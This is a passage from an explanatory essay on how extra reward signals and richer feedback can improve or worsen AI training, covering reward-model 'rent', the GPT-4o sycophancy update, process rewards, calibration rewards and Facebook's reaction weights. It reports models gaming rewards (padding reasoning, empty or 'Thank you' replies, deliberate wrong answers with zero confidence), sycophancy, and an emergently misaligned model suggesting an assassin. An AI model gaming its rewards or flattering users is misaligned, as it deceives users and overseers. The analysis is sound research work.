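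Most principal–agent models also assume that the employer knows every action open to the worker. The calculations here assume something similar, since someone has to list the qualities before weighting them. A developer therefore can't use the calculations to find a harm that nobody has thought of.

### Reward models as price-setters

Something like prices does appear in an experiment from October 2026. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) treat the reward model as a regulator and the AI as a firm that supplies whatever the regulator pays for. They trained small language models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, against two equally accurate reward models trained on the same preference data. Neither reward model could check facts. One rewarded confident, specific detail, and the other rewarded displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up.

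They then asked the trained models about studies, towns and companies that don't exist, and separately asked them ordinary factual questions. Each cell gives the results for two starting models.

| Training | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 83%, 95% | 10%, 21% |
| Reward for confident detail | 97%, 100% | 10%, 10% |
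| Reward for displays of diligence | 17%, 30% | 67%, 98% |

The models' behaviour followed the rewards. They already made things up often before this training, so the first reward model could not make this much worse. The second reduced it greatly, but mostly because the models learned not to answer. Overall, between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in reward was "rent", meaning that it came with no matching improvement in the scores from two larger reward models, which stood in for true quality.

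The reward for confident detail is fixed, like a price set by an official tariff. It doesn't fall once every answer is full of such detail, whereas buyers in a glutted market would pay less. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the multitask account of training but no evidence for the incomplete-markets account.

### Several AI systems and many users

An equilibrium in economics requires several parties whose best choices depend on each other. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, describe one with a single user and several competing AI providers. A doctor consults AI systems whose objectives all include good treatment for patients, but each objective also favours the drugs of the company behind the system, so none is aligned with the doctor's. Because one company's sale is another's loss, the biases cancel, and the average of the systems'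 objectives is the doctor's own.

In general, let u be the user's objective and Uᵢ the objective of provider i. The condition is that some non-negative weights wᵢ, adding up to 1, and some constant c satisfy

|Σ wᵢUᵢ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the world. Apart from the constant, the user's objective then lies within ε of the *convex hull* of the providers' objectives, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the user does at least as well as with a perfectly aligned system, less 2ε. The proof assumes that the user would act on the best advice in the same way whichever provider gave it. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to that advice, so the weighted average of their objectives doesn't gain either. But that average is almost the user's own objective, so the user can't have much left to gain.

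The condition resembles market completeness. It is less demanding in that combinations of providers have to reproduce only the user's objective, whereas combinations of assets have to produce every pattern of income. But it is more demanding in that no provider's weight can be negative, whereas a household can hold a negative amount of an asset by selling it.

Neither condition is enough without competition. In an example from *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, a judge's objective is the sum of a prosecutor's and a defence lawyer's, and the defendant is guilty with probability ⅔. If each lawyer plans without considering the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence reveals just enough to get half of the guilty acquitted. The judge's expected payoff is then 5/3, compared with 2 under full information.

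Near-misses are less worrying here than in markets. A new provider can only enlarge the set of weighted averages, so the smallest possible ε never rises and the user's guarantee never gets worse. There is no such guarantee when a new asset is added to an incomplete economy. Collina and colleagues also tested the condition on language models given 100 variants of a prompt. The best weighted combination had about half the error of the best single variant on ethical judgements and about a quarter of its error on film ratings. A plain average did worse than the best single variant on films, so equal weighting didn't cancel the biases. The theory assumes that the user interprets and uses every system perfectly, which Collina and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

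With many users, a bad equilibrium becomes possible. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two providers and two users, presented here with illustrative numbers. The right answer is worth 1 to each user, and doing nothing is worth 0.1. Each provider wants a different user to get the answer, but cares twice as much that the other user does nothing. If a provider has to offer both users the same model, it earns ⅓ by telling the truth and ⅔ by revealing nothing. Both providers can therefore settle on revealing nothing, which leaves each user with 0.1. If they can give each user a different model, each provider informs the user it wants to help, and both users get 1.

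Collina and colleagues also prove that adding a new user can destroy existing users' guarantees when everyone shares the same models, but not when the models are personalised. This is closer to Hart's example than anything in a single training run. However, the harm still doesn't come through prices, and what is added is a user with different aims rather than a feedback channel.

### When AI systems enter real markets

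Actual prices matter again once AI systems buy, sell or work. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider AI shoppers that reflect their owners' wishes imperfectly. If prices stay fixed, each owner gets a slightly wrong basket of goods. If many shoppers make the same mistake, prices also shift and stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh say this second distortion disappears if each shopper is small relative to the market and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Copies of one model are unlikely to make independent mistakes. In one model they cite, though, shoppers' errors lower prices enough to leave consumers better off. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes another possible market, in which assistants with equal budgets bid for shared resources on their users' behalf.

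*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) contains the closest thing to a harmful price effect from better oversight. In its model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents that value both the firm's profit and a proxy score, which an agent might raise by passing a test without solving the intended problem. A firm can pay for verification, which reduces its agent's incentive to chase the proxy. One small firm doing this doesn't affect wages, but when all firms do it, the increase in useful AI work raises demand for workers. Wages then rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable. Because the agents care about profit, this pushes them part of the way back towards the proxy. More verification across all firms therefore doesn't always raise welfare after subtracting its cost.

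The price effect only partly offsets the benefit, and Pinter finds that firms can gain by jointly moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification. The size of the effect in a real economy is unknown. Pinter's parameter values come partly from asking AI models what would be plausible.

### Can't the developer just turn a channel off?

AI training has an advantage here because a developer can switch off any reward signal, unlike the government with its tea tax or a trader facing a new market.

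Removing a reward doesn't remove what the model has already learned. In the experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, neither reward model gave a higher reward for agreeing with a user's mistaken suggestion than for correcting it. The habit of agreeing still survived reinforcement learning. Among answers that committed to one side, the effect of a wrong suggestion stayed within nine percentage points of its starting level. Neither reward model could detect the problem, and the habit persists only until someone builds a feedback channel that can.

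### Does it matter that training stops early?

The most alarming theorems describe optimisation to the limit, and training doesn't go that far. Marklund and colleagues cite several earlier papers that propose limiting optimisation as a safeguard, and the rent-seeking experiments suggest that such limits help. In one run, rent made up 7 per cent of the gain in reward after 50 steps and 39 per cent after 600. True quality levelled off without a significant fall, which the researchers attribute to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In single exploratory runs, quality fell from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations under a loose penalty and by at most 0.007 under tight ones.

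The result is similar in the three-quality model. Raising the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 1 lowers the value from 1.732 to 1.633. Stopping a fifth of the way, at 0.6, lowers it only to 1.725, a loss about 7 per cent as large. Stopping early therefore protects well against large losses, but it doesn't change the direction of the effect, and it also gives up some of the benefit of channels that help.

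### Behaviour that spreads beyond the reward

A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way even if the contract doesn't mention it, because law and custom fill that gap. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield used this example to argue that AI systems need some way to draw on the norms around them. Language models learn from human writing, so they may already fill in some of these gaps. If so, they won't necessarily neglect a quality just because training doesn't reward it.

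Learned behaviour can also generalise in harmful ways. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code. The model then also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin, although no one had rewarded that advice.

In the three-quality model, spreading means that a reward for one quality changes the weights on others. If a reward for accuracy also raises the weight on long-term benefit from 0.5 to 0.8, the value rises from 1.633 to 1.673. If it lowers that weight to 0.2, the value falls to 1.497. These shifts are invented, but they change the value more than fine-tuning the weight on accuracy did. A developer who calculates the effect on each quality separately could easily misjudge which channel to add.

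### Preferences that training changes

Principal–agent models usually take the worker's preferences as fixed, but training an AI is meant to change its preferences. It also isn't clear that language models have stable preferences. Hadfield and Koh report that several experiments found that the models' choices were consistent with maximising expected utility, while other work disputes that their preferences are stable or easy to steer. They add that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

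Wang and Huang's weights are best read as describing a model at one stage of training. Wang and Huang do allow that the model may come to share the designer's aims, which lowers λ, the degree to which reward drives behaviour. They argue that extra channels are especially valuable at that point because the channels introduce no new distortions. The three-quality example contradicts this, because the second channel helped much less when the model already gave unrewarded qualities some weight than when it ignored them.

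## Have extra reward signals made AI systems worse?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update, trained partly with a new reward signal, is probably the best-known case of an extra signal apparently making an AI system worse. The case is hard to interpret because OpenAI changed several things at once. Experiments on mathematics and question answering are narrower but easier to interpret.

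### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable to try because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

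The combined model was *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the shift larger.

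OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. Automated tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly mention sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. The company released the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns.

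The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to add tests for sycophancy.

The A/B test had a weakness that OpenAI doesn't discuss. Such tests measure, among other things, how often users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are a partly independent check on a model that hasn't trained on them. Using a check as a reward weakens it, because a good result may then only mean that the training worked.

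### Second best, or just a bad weight?

OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It published no experiment that added only the ratings, and it did not publish the weights. It also suspected that the memory feature worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The episode is therefore good evidence that the changes together made the assistant worse, but much weaker evidence that the ratings did.

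Parts of the story fit the theory of the second best. The ratings measure something users value, but rewarding high ratings seems to have displaced a quality that no release test covered. Each change had also looked beneficial on its own. The savings-advice example shows how changes that help separately can do harm together. Accuracy has weight 1 in that example, and the tactful answer wins whenever the weight on pleasantness is between ¼ and ⅔. Suppose two changes each add 0.4 to the weight on pleasantness. A team that tested them separately would approve both, because either change alone makes the tactful answer win and raises the outcome from 19 to 22. Together they bring the weight to 0.8, so the flattering answer wins and the outcome falls to 16.

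But bad weighting alone could produce the same observable results. We can distinguish the two by imagining that the developer in the example could also measure long-term benefit and rewarded it at its true value.

| Weight on pleasantness | Winner if long-term benefit has no channel | Winner if it has one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Tactful | Tactful |
| 1 | Flattering | Tactful |
| 4 | Flattering | Flattering |

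At a weight of 1, the harm is a true second-best effect, because the weight would be right if nothing were missing from the reward. At a weight of 4, the developer has weighted pleasantness too heavily, and flattery still scores highest with every channel in place. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which row the update belongs in without knowing the weights. If the primary signal was already restraining sycophancy, as OpenAI believes, then the relevant quality wasn't entirely missing from the reward, which slightly favors bad weighting as the explanation.

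Facebook had trouble with a similar signal when it used emoji reactions to rank posts, but the closest thing to a controlled test is Meta's later experiment with heart emojis. Meta raised only the weight on that signal, and scores for helpfulness and safety fell. This result makes OpenAI's diagnosis more believable, although Meta was testing a different chatbot and a different signal.

### Paying for each step of the reasoning

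Mathematics allows cleaner tests, because a program can check whether the final answer is right. But if the reward depends only on that check, a sound derivation and a lucky guess earn the same reward. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this is why models learn to guess an answer and then verify it, and proposes penalising bad methods as well as wrong answers. It doesn't claim to have shown the cause, which would take a controlled training experiment.

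The usual way to reward good method is a *process reward*, which scores each step of the reasoning. People can't mark millions of steps during training, so another model, called a process reward model, scores them. These models make odd mistakes. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) describes one that gave 0.973 to a step requiring a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process rewards and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a model built for mathematics and programming, describes a first version, R1-Zero, that had only two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for following the required format. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

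DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of this training because it had seen them exploited during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates the work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists two more reasons the company dropped process rewards in particular: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek published no scores for the abandoned attempt, so we have one team's informed judgment but no measure of the harm.

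In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) built a process reward model from human marks on individual steps, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 8,000 problems. They reported scores averaged over five sets of test problems.

| Rewards used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 39.5 |
| Answer checks on every problem | 48.3 |
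| Sum of step scores, with or without answer checks on a tenth of the problems | about 30 |
| Worst step score | 49.3 |
| Worst step score, plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems | **53.3** |

Reinforcement learning normally adds up all the rewards that follow an action. Doing this with step scores made training collapse after 25 steps and left the model worse than it was before training. The model had learned to collect rewards for thinking about the problem without solving it.

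An invented example shows why adding up step scores is dangerous. One solution has four good steps that score 0.9 each, and another has ten mediocre steps that score 0.5 each. The totals are 3.6 and 5, so the longer solution gets the higher reward. If the worst step alone sets the reward, the solutions get 0.9 and 0.5, and the shorter one comes out ahead. The process reward model is the same in both cases, as it was in the experiment, and only the rule for combining its scores differs.

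The worst-step rule has the opposite weakness, since adding a step can never raise the reward. Without answer checks, the model eventually learned to reply "Thank you" or to leave the response empty. The process reward model scored these replies highly because it evaluated each step without information about whether anything followed. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this.

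The last row of the table is the best evidence that process rewards can help, but it is weaker than it looks. Nearly all of the five-point gain over answer checks alone came from one set of problems, AMC23, where the score rose from 60 to 82.5. The average on the other four sets rose only from 45.3 to 46.0. Cheng and colleagues also reported scores for the best saved version of each model, which hides any later decline. But two other starting models gained 3.8 and 2.7 points, spread more evenly over the tests, and all three runs with process rewards had only a tenth as many answer checks as the runs they beat.

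In a further run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on the step scores, and training collapsed after 365 steps. They blame long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted and the process reward model failed to penalise. The collapse also looks like simple overweighting, and they don't report an experiment that separates the two explanations.

Other researchers have seen both kinds of cheating. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes models that added many correct but unnecessary steps, or cut their reasoning to almost nothing, without getting more answers right. It also covers safer ways to combine the two rewards. One method for writing code makes the reward for reasoning depend on how the code runs. Another uses step scores only to compare answers that are already correct, so a wrong answer gains nothing from well-scored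 steps and the new signal can't reward the model for giving up accuracy.

### DeepSeek's other signals

DeepSeek added reward signals when it turned R1-Zero into the model it released. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed English with Chinese, so the company began to reward the share of words in the right language. When it tested this reward on a smaller model, the language stayed consistent throughout training, whereas the mixing got steadily worse without the reward. Mathematics scores stayed about the same with the reward, but programming scores fell slightly.

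DeepSeek kept the reward because people find the result more readable. Whether the model got worse depends on whether its users care more about readable reasoning or a small difference in programming skill, and benchmarks can't determine that.

A reward model for helpfulness caused more trouble. When DeepSeek trained against it, the reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, got worse. DeepSeek responded by applying the reward model only to the final summary shown to users, to interfere less with the reasoning, and using it only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Over that stage, the share of hard programming problems that the model solved rose from 33.2 to 34.4 per cent. This limited use did no visible harm to programming, though DeepSeek published no matching run without the signal.

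### Rewarding honest confidence

Training on correct answers alone has a cost of its own. A model that guesses loses nothing by guessing confidently, so it learns to sound sure of everything. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a reward for *calibration*, which means that answers given with 70 per cent confidence should be right 70 per cent of the time. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

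c − (q − c)²

The second part is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used. It penalises confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones.

At first sight a model could cheat by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence, which earns a perfect calibration score. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the model does best to report q = p, and its expected reward is then

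p · [1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p) · p² = p²

Since p² rises with p, a better answer always gets a higher reward. The model can therefore report its uncertainty accurately and still have an incentive to answer well.

Other calibration scores don't all share this property. The logarithmic score penalises a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. With that score in place of the Brier score, the expected reward for an honest answer is

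p + p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

The table compares the two. The middle column is a calculation, not in the paper, of what happens if the developer halves the weight on correctness but leaves the Brier score unchanged.

| Chance of being right | Brier score, correctness at weight 1 | Brier score, correctness at weight ½ | Logarithmic score, correctness at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
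| 30% | 0.09 | −0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

With the logarithmic score, an honest attempt gets more reward on average than a deliberate error only if its chance of being right is above about 65 per cent. Giving correctness more weight lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. The Brier penalty has an upper limit, so giving correctness as much weight as calibration is enough to prevent deliberate errors from getting more reward. With any less weight, they get more reward on the hardest questions. Developers rarely know exactly how far they can dilute an old signal before a new one does harm.

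In practice the Brier version worked well. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Adding the calibration reward lowered accuracy from 63.0 to 62.1 per cent and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the extra reward raised accuracy from 53.9 to 56.2 per cent and cut the gap from 0.46 to 0.21. Two other starting models also became better calibrated, with little loss of accuracy on HotpotQA.

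The results were more mixed after training on mathematics. The extra reward barely changed accuracy on mathematics problems, but accuracy on other subjects was 50.9 per cent with it and 52.5 per cent without it. Calibration improved on both the mathematics problems and the other subjects.

Damani and colleagues also tested the failures. In a guessing game with five options, the model could instead give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the logarithmic score, it did so almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration and an accuracy of 0. With the Brier score it kept guessing, and was right 34.4 per cent of the time. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic score reached an accuracy of 59.5 per cent. It still had an incentive to cheat on hard questions, but didn't learn to do so. The researchers think the data and the model's size affect whether it does.

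The worst result came from replacing the reward for correctness with the Brier score. The accuracy of a model that had already learned to answer well fell to zero, because a wrong answer given with zero confidence gets the best possible score. When the researchers applied this reward only to the part of the response that discusses confidence, accuracy stayed at 62 per cent. Rewarding a model's confessions separately from its answers applies the same idea, keeping the new signal away from behaviour that the old one already shaped.

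### Averaging several reward models

So far, each new signal has measured something different from the old ones. Developers also combine several reward models meant to measure the same thing, hoping their errors will cancel out. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) work out when the errors do cancel.

They start from the training objective in which β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Its exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. An error in the score therefore has an exponential effect. If a reward model overrates a flattering answer, halving β squares the advantage the error gives that answer.

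Suppose a developer trains a model against the average of n reward models drawn independently from the same source, such as repeated training runs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as n grows, the result approaches that of training on the source's average score, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The developer gets the best result that β allows if the average score equals the true objective, but if the reward models share a mistake, the trained model learns it.

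The calculation below applies the formula to an invented case. An assistant starts out equally likely to give a sound answer or a flattering one, the sound answer is truly better by 1, and β is 0.5. Each reward model's comparison of the two answers is off by 2, with equal probability in either direction. In the last column, every reward model also overrates the flattering answer by 1.5.

| Reward models averaged | Sound answers, errors independent | Sound answers, with a shared error as well |
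|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 48% |
| 4 | 77% | 36% |
| 16 | 84% | 30% |
| Very many | 88% | 27% |

Averaging helps a great deal in the middle column but does harm in the last. A single biased reward model may happen to err in favour of sound answers, which cancels part of the bias. In a large group, these chance errors average out and the shared bias decides the outcome. Monteiro Paes and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and it depends on the numbers. If the shared bias were small enough that sound answers still scored higher on average, a large group would do better than a single model in the last column too.

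A stronger penalty for drifting limits both the harm from biased reward models and the benefit from unbiased ones. With β at 5, a very large group of biased models lowers the share of sound answers only from 50 to 47.5 per cent, and a very large group of unbiased models raises it only to 55 per cent.

Reward models in a group are likely to share errors, because developers often build them all from the same base model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no new experiments on averaging, but they cite several earlier ones in which it reduced reward hacking. They also cite work in which shared mistakes survived averaging, a pattern known as *herding*. If most users enjoy flattery, averaging wouldn't have helped with the thumbs ratings, because more ratings would have measured that enjoyment more precisely.

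### How the harm compares with the benefit

We can't tell from these cases how often extra signals do harm. Companies rarely publish measurements of signals they tried and dropped, and researchers who propose a new reward usually report the version that worked. The benefits are at least as well documented as the harms. Damani and colleagues removed most of their model's overconfidence on HotpotQA and lost less than one point of accuracy, a better tradeoff than any DeepSeek or OpenAI reported for their added signals.

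How developers combined a signal with the others mattered more than whether they added it. The same process reward model led to a score of about 30 when training added up its scores and 53.3 when training used the worst one. The helpfulness reward did harm in larger amounts, and the effect of the Brier score depends on how much weight correctness keeps. None of the experiments compared the best mix of rewards that includes the new signal with the best mix that leaves it out, so they give no reason to doubt that a developer who re-optimises perfectly would gain. They do show that adding a signal in an ordinary way can make a system much worse, and that finding a good way to add it may take a research project.

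The laboratory failures were also easy to see. Cheng and colleagues had answers to check against and noticed the collapse after 25 training steps. Damani and colleagues could see that accuracy was zero. OpenAI had no such check for sycophancy, and the update reached ChatGPT's users before the company knew anything was wrong.

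## Do richer ways of giving feedback help or hurt?

A rater in RLHF usually sees two answers and picks the better one. The developer could learn more by also asking the rater how much better it is, or for a corrected version. A product could offer its users more feedback buttons. Researchers have tested richer ratings on language models and corrections on simulated robots. The best evidence about buttons comes from social media, where ranking systems respond to billions of clicks.

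### What a comparison leaves out

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two models and three prompts. On one prompt, Model A avoids a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100 to the user. Model B answers the other two prompts slightly better, which is worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A is better overall by 99.6.

A training method that learns from comparisons alone provably cannot always give a developer the right model. Two developers might agree about which answer is better for every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most, so that one would choose model A and the other model B. Their comparison data would be identical, so any method would give them both the same model, and one of them would get the wrong one.

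To get round this, RLHF infers the strength of a preference from how consistently raters choose. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the gap between two answers' scores at ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who pick the better one. A 73 per cent majority implies a gap of about 1, and 99 per cent implies about 4.6. But nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake and medical advice that isn't dangerous, so the formula treats the two improvements as about equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so nobody can observe p.

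### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum borrow a remedy from experimental economics. Raters pick the better answer and then state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, whereas a five-star answer isn't necessarily five times as good as a one-star answer. Training fits a reward function r to the stated amounts w by minimising the sum of

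(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

over all the judgements. If the amounts are accurate and there is enough data, this procedure provably finds the best model available.

Five people made more than 25,000 of these judgements. They reported informally that each took 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain comparison. Whitfill and Slocum then compared two versions of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on raters' judgements without a separate reward model. One version used only the raters' choices, and the other used the amounts.

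In the most direct test, the two candidate models differed on three prompts, so raters could say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for training on choices. The gap may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers piloted several set-ups and expanded the one that looked promising.

A larger test used a reward model instead of people, both to label the training data and to grade the results. The average grade was 50 per cent higher when training used the exact gaps between the reward model's scores. This shows how useful exact strengths of preference would be, but the test did not examine whether people can report them.

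The last test used the raters' real judgements to train a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer the rater preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with each case weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Favours the preferred answer when the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Favours the preferred answer when the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
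| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The amounts shifted training from style towards substance, as intended, but didn't make the model right more often. The gains are small, and several figures are close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The results also depend heavily on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the first row became 50 per cent for choices and 65 per cent for amounts. With a stronger one, both were 34 per cent. The raters never paid anything, and in a separate check they agreed with each other only about 67 per cent of the time.

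### When strong feelings point the wrong way

The guarantee for stated amounts assumes that the amounts reflect everything the developer wants. If a channel is missing, learning how strongly raters feel can lead the developer to a worse model. In this invented example, the developer chooses between a candid model and a flattering one.

| Question | Model the rater prefers | Amount the rater would pay | True advantage of the candid model |
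|---|---|---|---|
| Is my business plan any good? | Flattering | 5 | 6 |
| Why did my bread not rise? | Candid | 1 | 1 |
| Which train should I take? | Candid | 1 | 1 |

The rater's comparisons favour the candid model by two to one. When the rater also reports how strongly they prefer each answer, these amounts favour the flattering model by 5 to 2, although the candid model is better by 8. The rater is honest, but doesn't yet know how the business will turn out and feels most strongly about the one question they have misjudged.

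This is the medical example in reverse, and the arithmetic can't show which case is more common. Richer ratings help if raters feel most strongly about the things that matter most. Whitfill and Slocum's results offer weak evidence that they do. The researchers had the AI model Claude rate the importance of each difference, then weighted cases by its ratings. Training on amounts scored 49 per cent and training on choices scored 46 per cent.

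### Six kinds of feedback at once

A developer can also collect several kinds of response. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six of them:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections of bad behaviour
- scores for whole types of situation
- comparisons between types of situation

The researchers trained software agents in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. For each kind of feedback, they generated about 10,000 examples, trained a reward model on them, and trained an agent to score well on that reward model. Feedback about types of situation generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. Comparisons, the standard choice, had no clear advantage.

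Combining all six kinds of feedback was less reliable than using the best one. When Metz and colleagues averaged the six reward models, the agent in a running task did as well as with the best single kind. In a walking task, the average did no better than a typical single kind and sometimes did worse.

A preliminary trial in the running task suggests why. Every pair of feedback kinds without corrections did better than either kind alone, but mixes with corrections did worse. Corrections had produced the weakest agents, yet the average weighted all kinds equally. Giving corrections zero weight would have avoided the problem.

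In these experiments, a program rather than people generated the feedback, using each environment's true reward or expert agents trained on that reward. The researchers added random errors in some runs. Every kind of feedback was therefore based on the complete true objective. The experiments show that a mixture can give disappointing results even then, but they don't test what happens when all six kinds of feedback leave out the same quality. They also make some kinds of feedback look better than they would with people, because a program that knows the true reward can easily score thousands of types of situation, which people would find hard.

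### Facebook's reaction buttons

In 2016 Facebook began letting users respond to a post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" as well as "like". Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, used internal documents to show how much each reaction counted when Facebook ranked posts. The table gives each reaction's weight, measured in likes.

| From | Angry | Love and sad | Haha and wow |
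|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

(Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* disagrees about 2018 and reports that only the weight on anger fell.)

Facebook gave reactions more weight than likes because it wanted to reverse a decline in how much people posted, and it reasoned that choosing a reaction takes more effort than clicking "like". A staff member warned that the weights might promote controversial posts and let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Staff proposed lower weights for some reactions that year, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. When it finally set the weight on anger to zero, its data scientists found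 that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while remaining as active as before.

Critics of the story replied that Facebook had not singled out anger. Wolfe (2021), in *If You Think Facebook Is Full of Dubious Outrage-Bait*, pointed out that "love" had the same weight as "angry" and that people clicked it far more often, 11 billion times a week against 429 million. Since each of these reactions counted as five likes, love contributed 55 billion points a week and anger about 2.1 billion, alongside 63 billion ordinary likes. The Cato Institute added that it makes sense to treat a rarer reaction as a stronger signal of interest.

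The reply corrects the impression that Facebook set out to reward anger specifically. It doesn't show that the weight on anger was harmless, because a ranking compares individual posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on the bad ones. Suppose a family photo gets 1,000 likes, and a false story gets 300 likes and 150 angry reactions. If an angry reaction counts as five likes, the story scores 1,050 and ranks above the photo, but if it counts as zero, the story scores only 300. The improvement after September 2020 also suggests that angry reactions mattered despite their small share of the total, though Facebook changed other weights in the same overhaul, which may explain part of the improvement.

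### The buttons and the weights on them

The buttons themselves gave Facebook useful information. Unlike a like button, they showed which posts made people angry, so data scientists could study what those posts had in common. In April 2019 the company began using the reactions to demote posts that drew disproportionate anger.

The damage came from giving every reaction the same positive weight, which discarded the distinction the new buttons made possible. Someone who clicked "angry" to object to a post helped it spread. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had encouraged a user to express dislike in this way.

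The right weight is harder to determine. People also get angry at reports of police abuse or corrupt governments, and Facebook staff noted that such posts might be essential to protest movements. Zero appears to have been better than the earlier positive weights. The documents don't make clear what the 2019 demotions achieved, so they don't establish whether a negative weight would have been even better.

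Even so, the effect of an interface can't be fully separated from the effect of its weights, because people adapt to both. According to Merrill and Oremus, Facebook often set high weights on new features to encourage people to use them, and anyone hoping for a wide audience would learn which posts did well. Facebook's research in 2019 found that political figures were exploiting the angry reaction. Other people gamed the ranking by posting comments of a single full stop, each of which counted as much as 15 likes.

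### Asking users what they want to see

A platform can also ask its users directly. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

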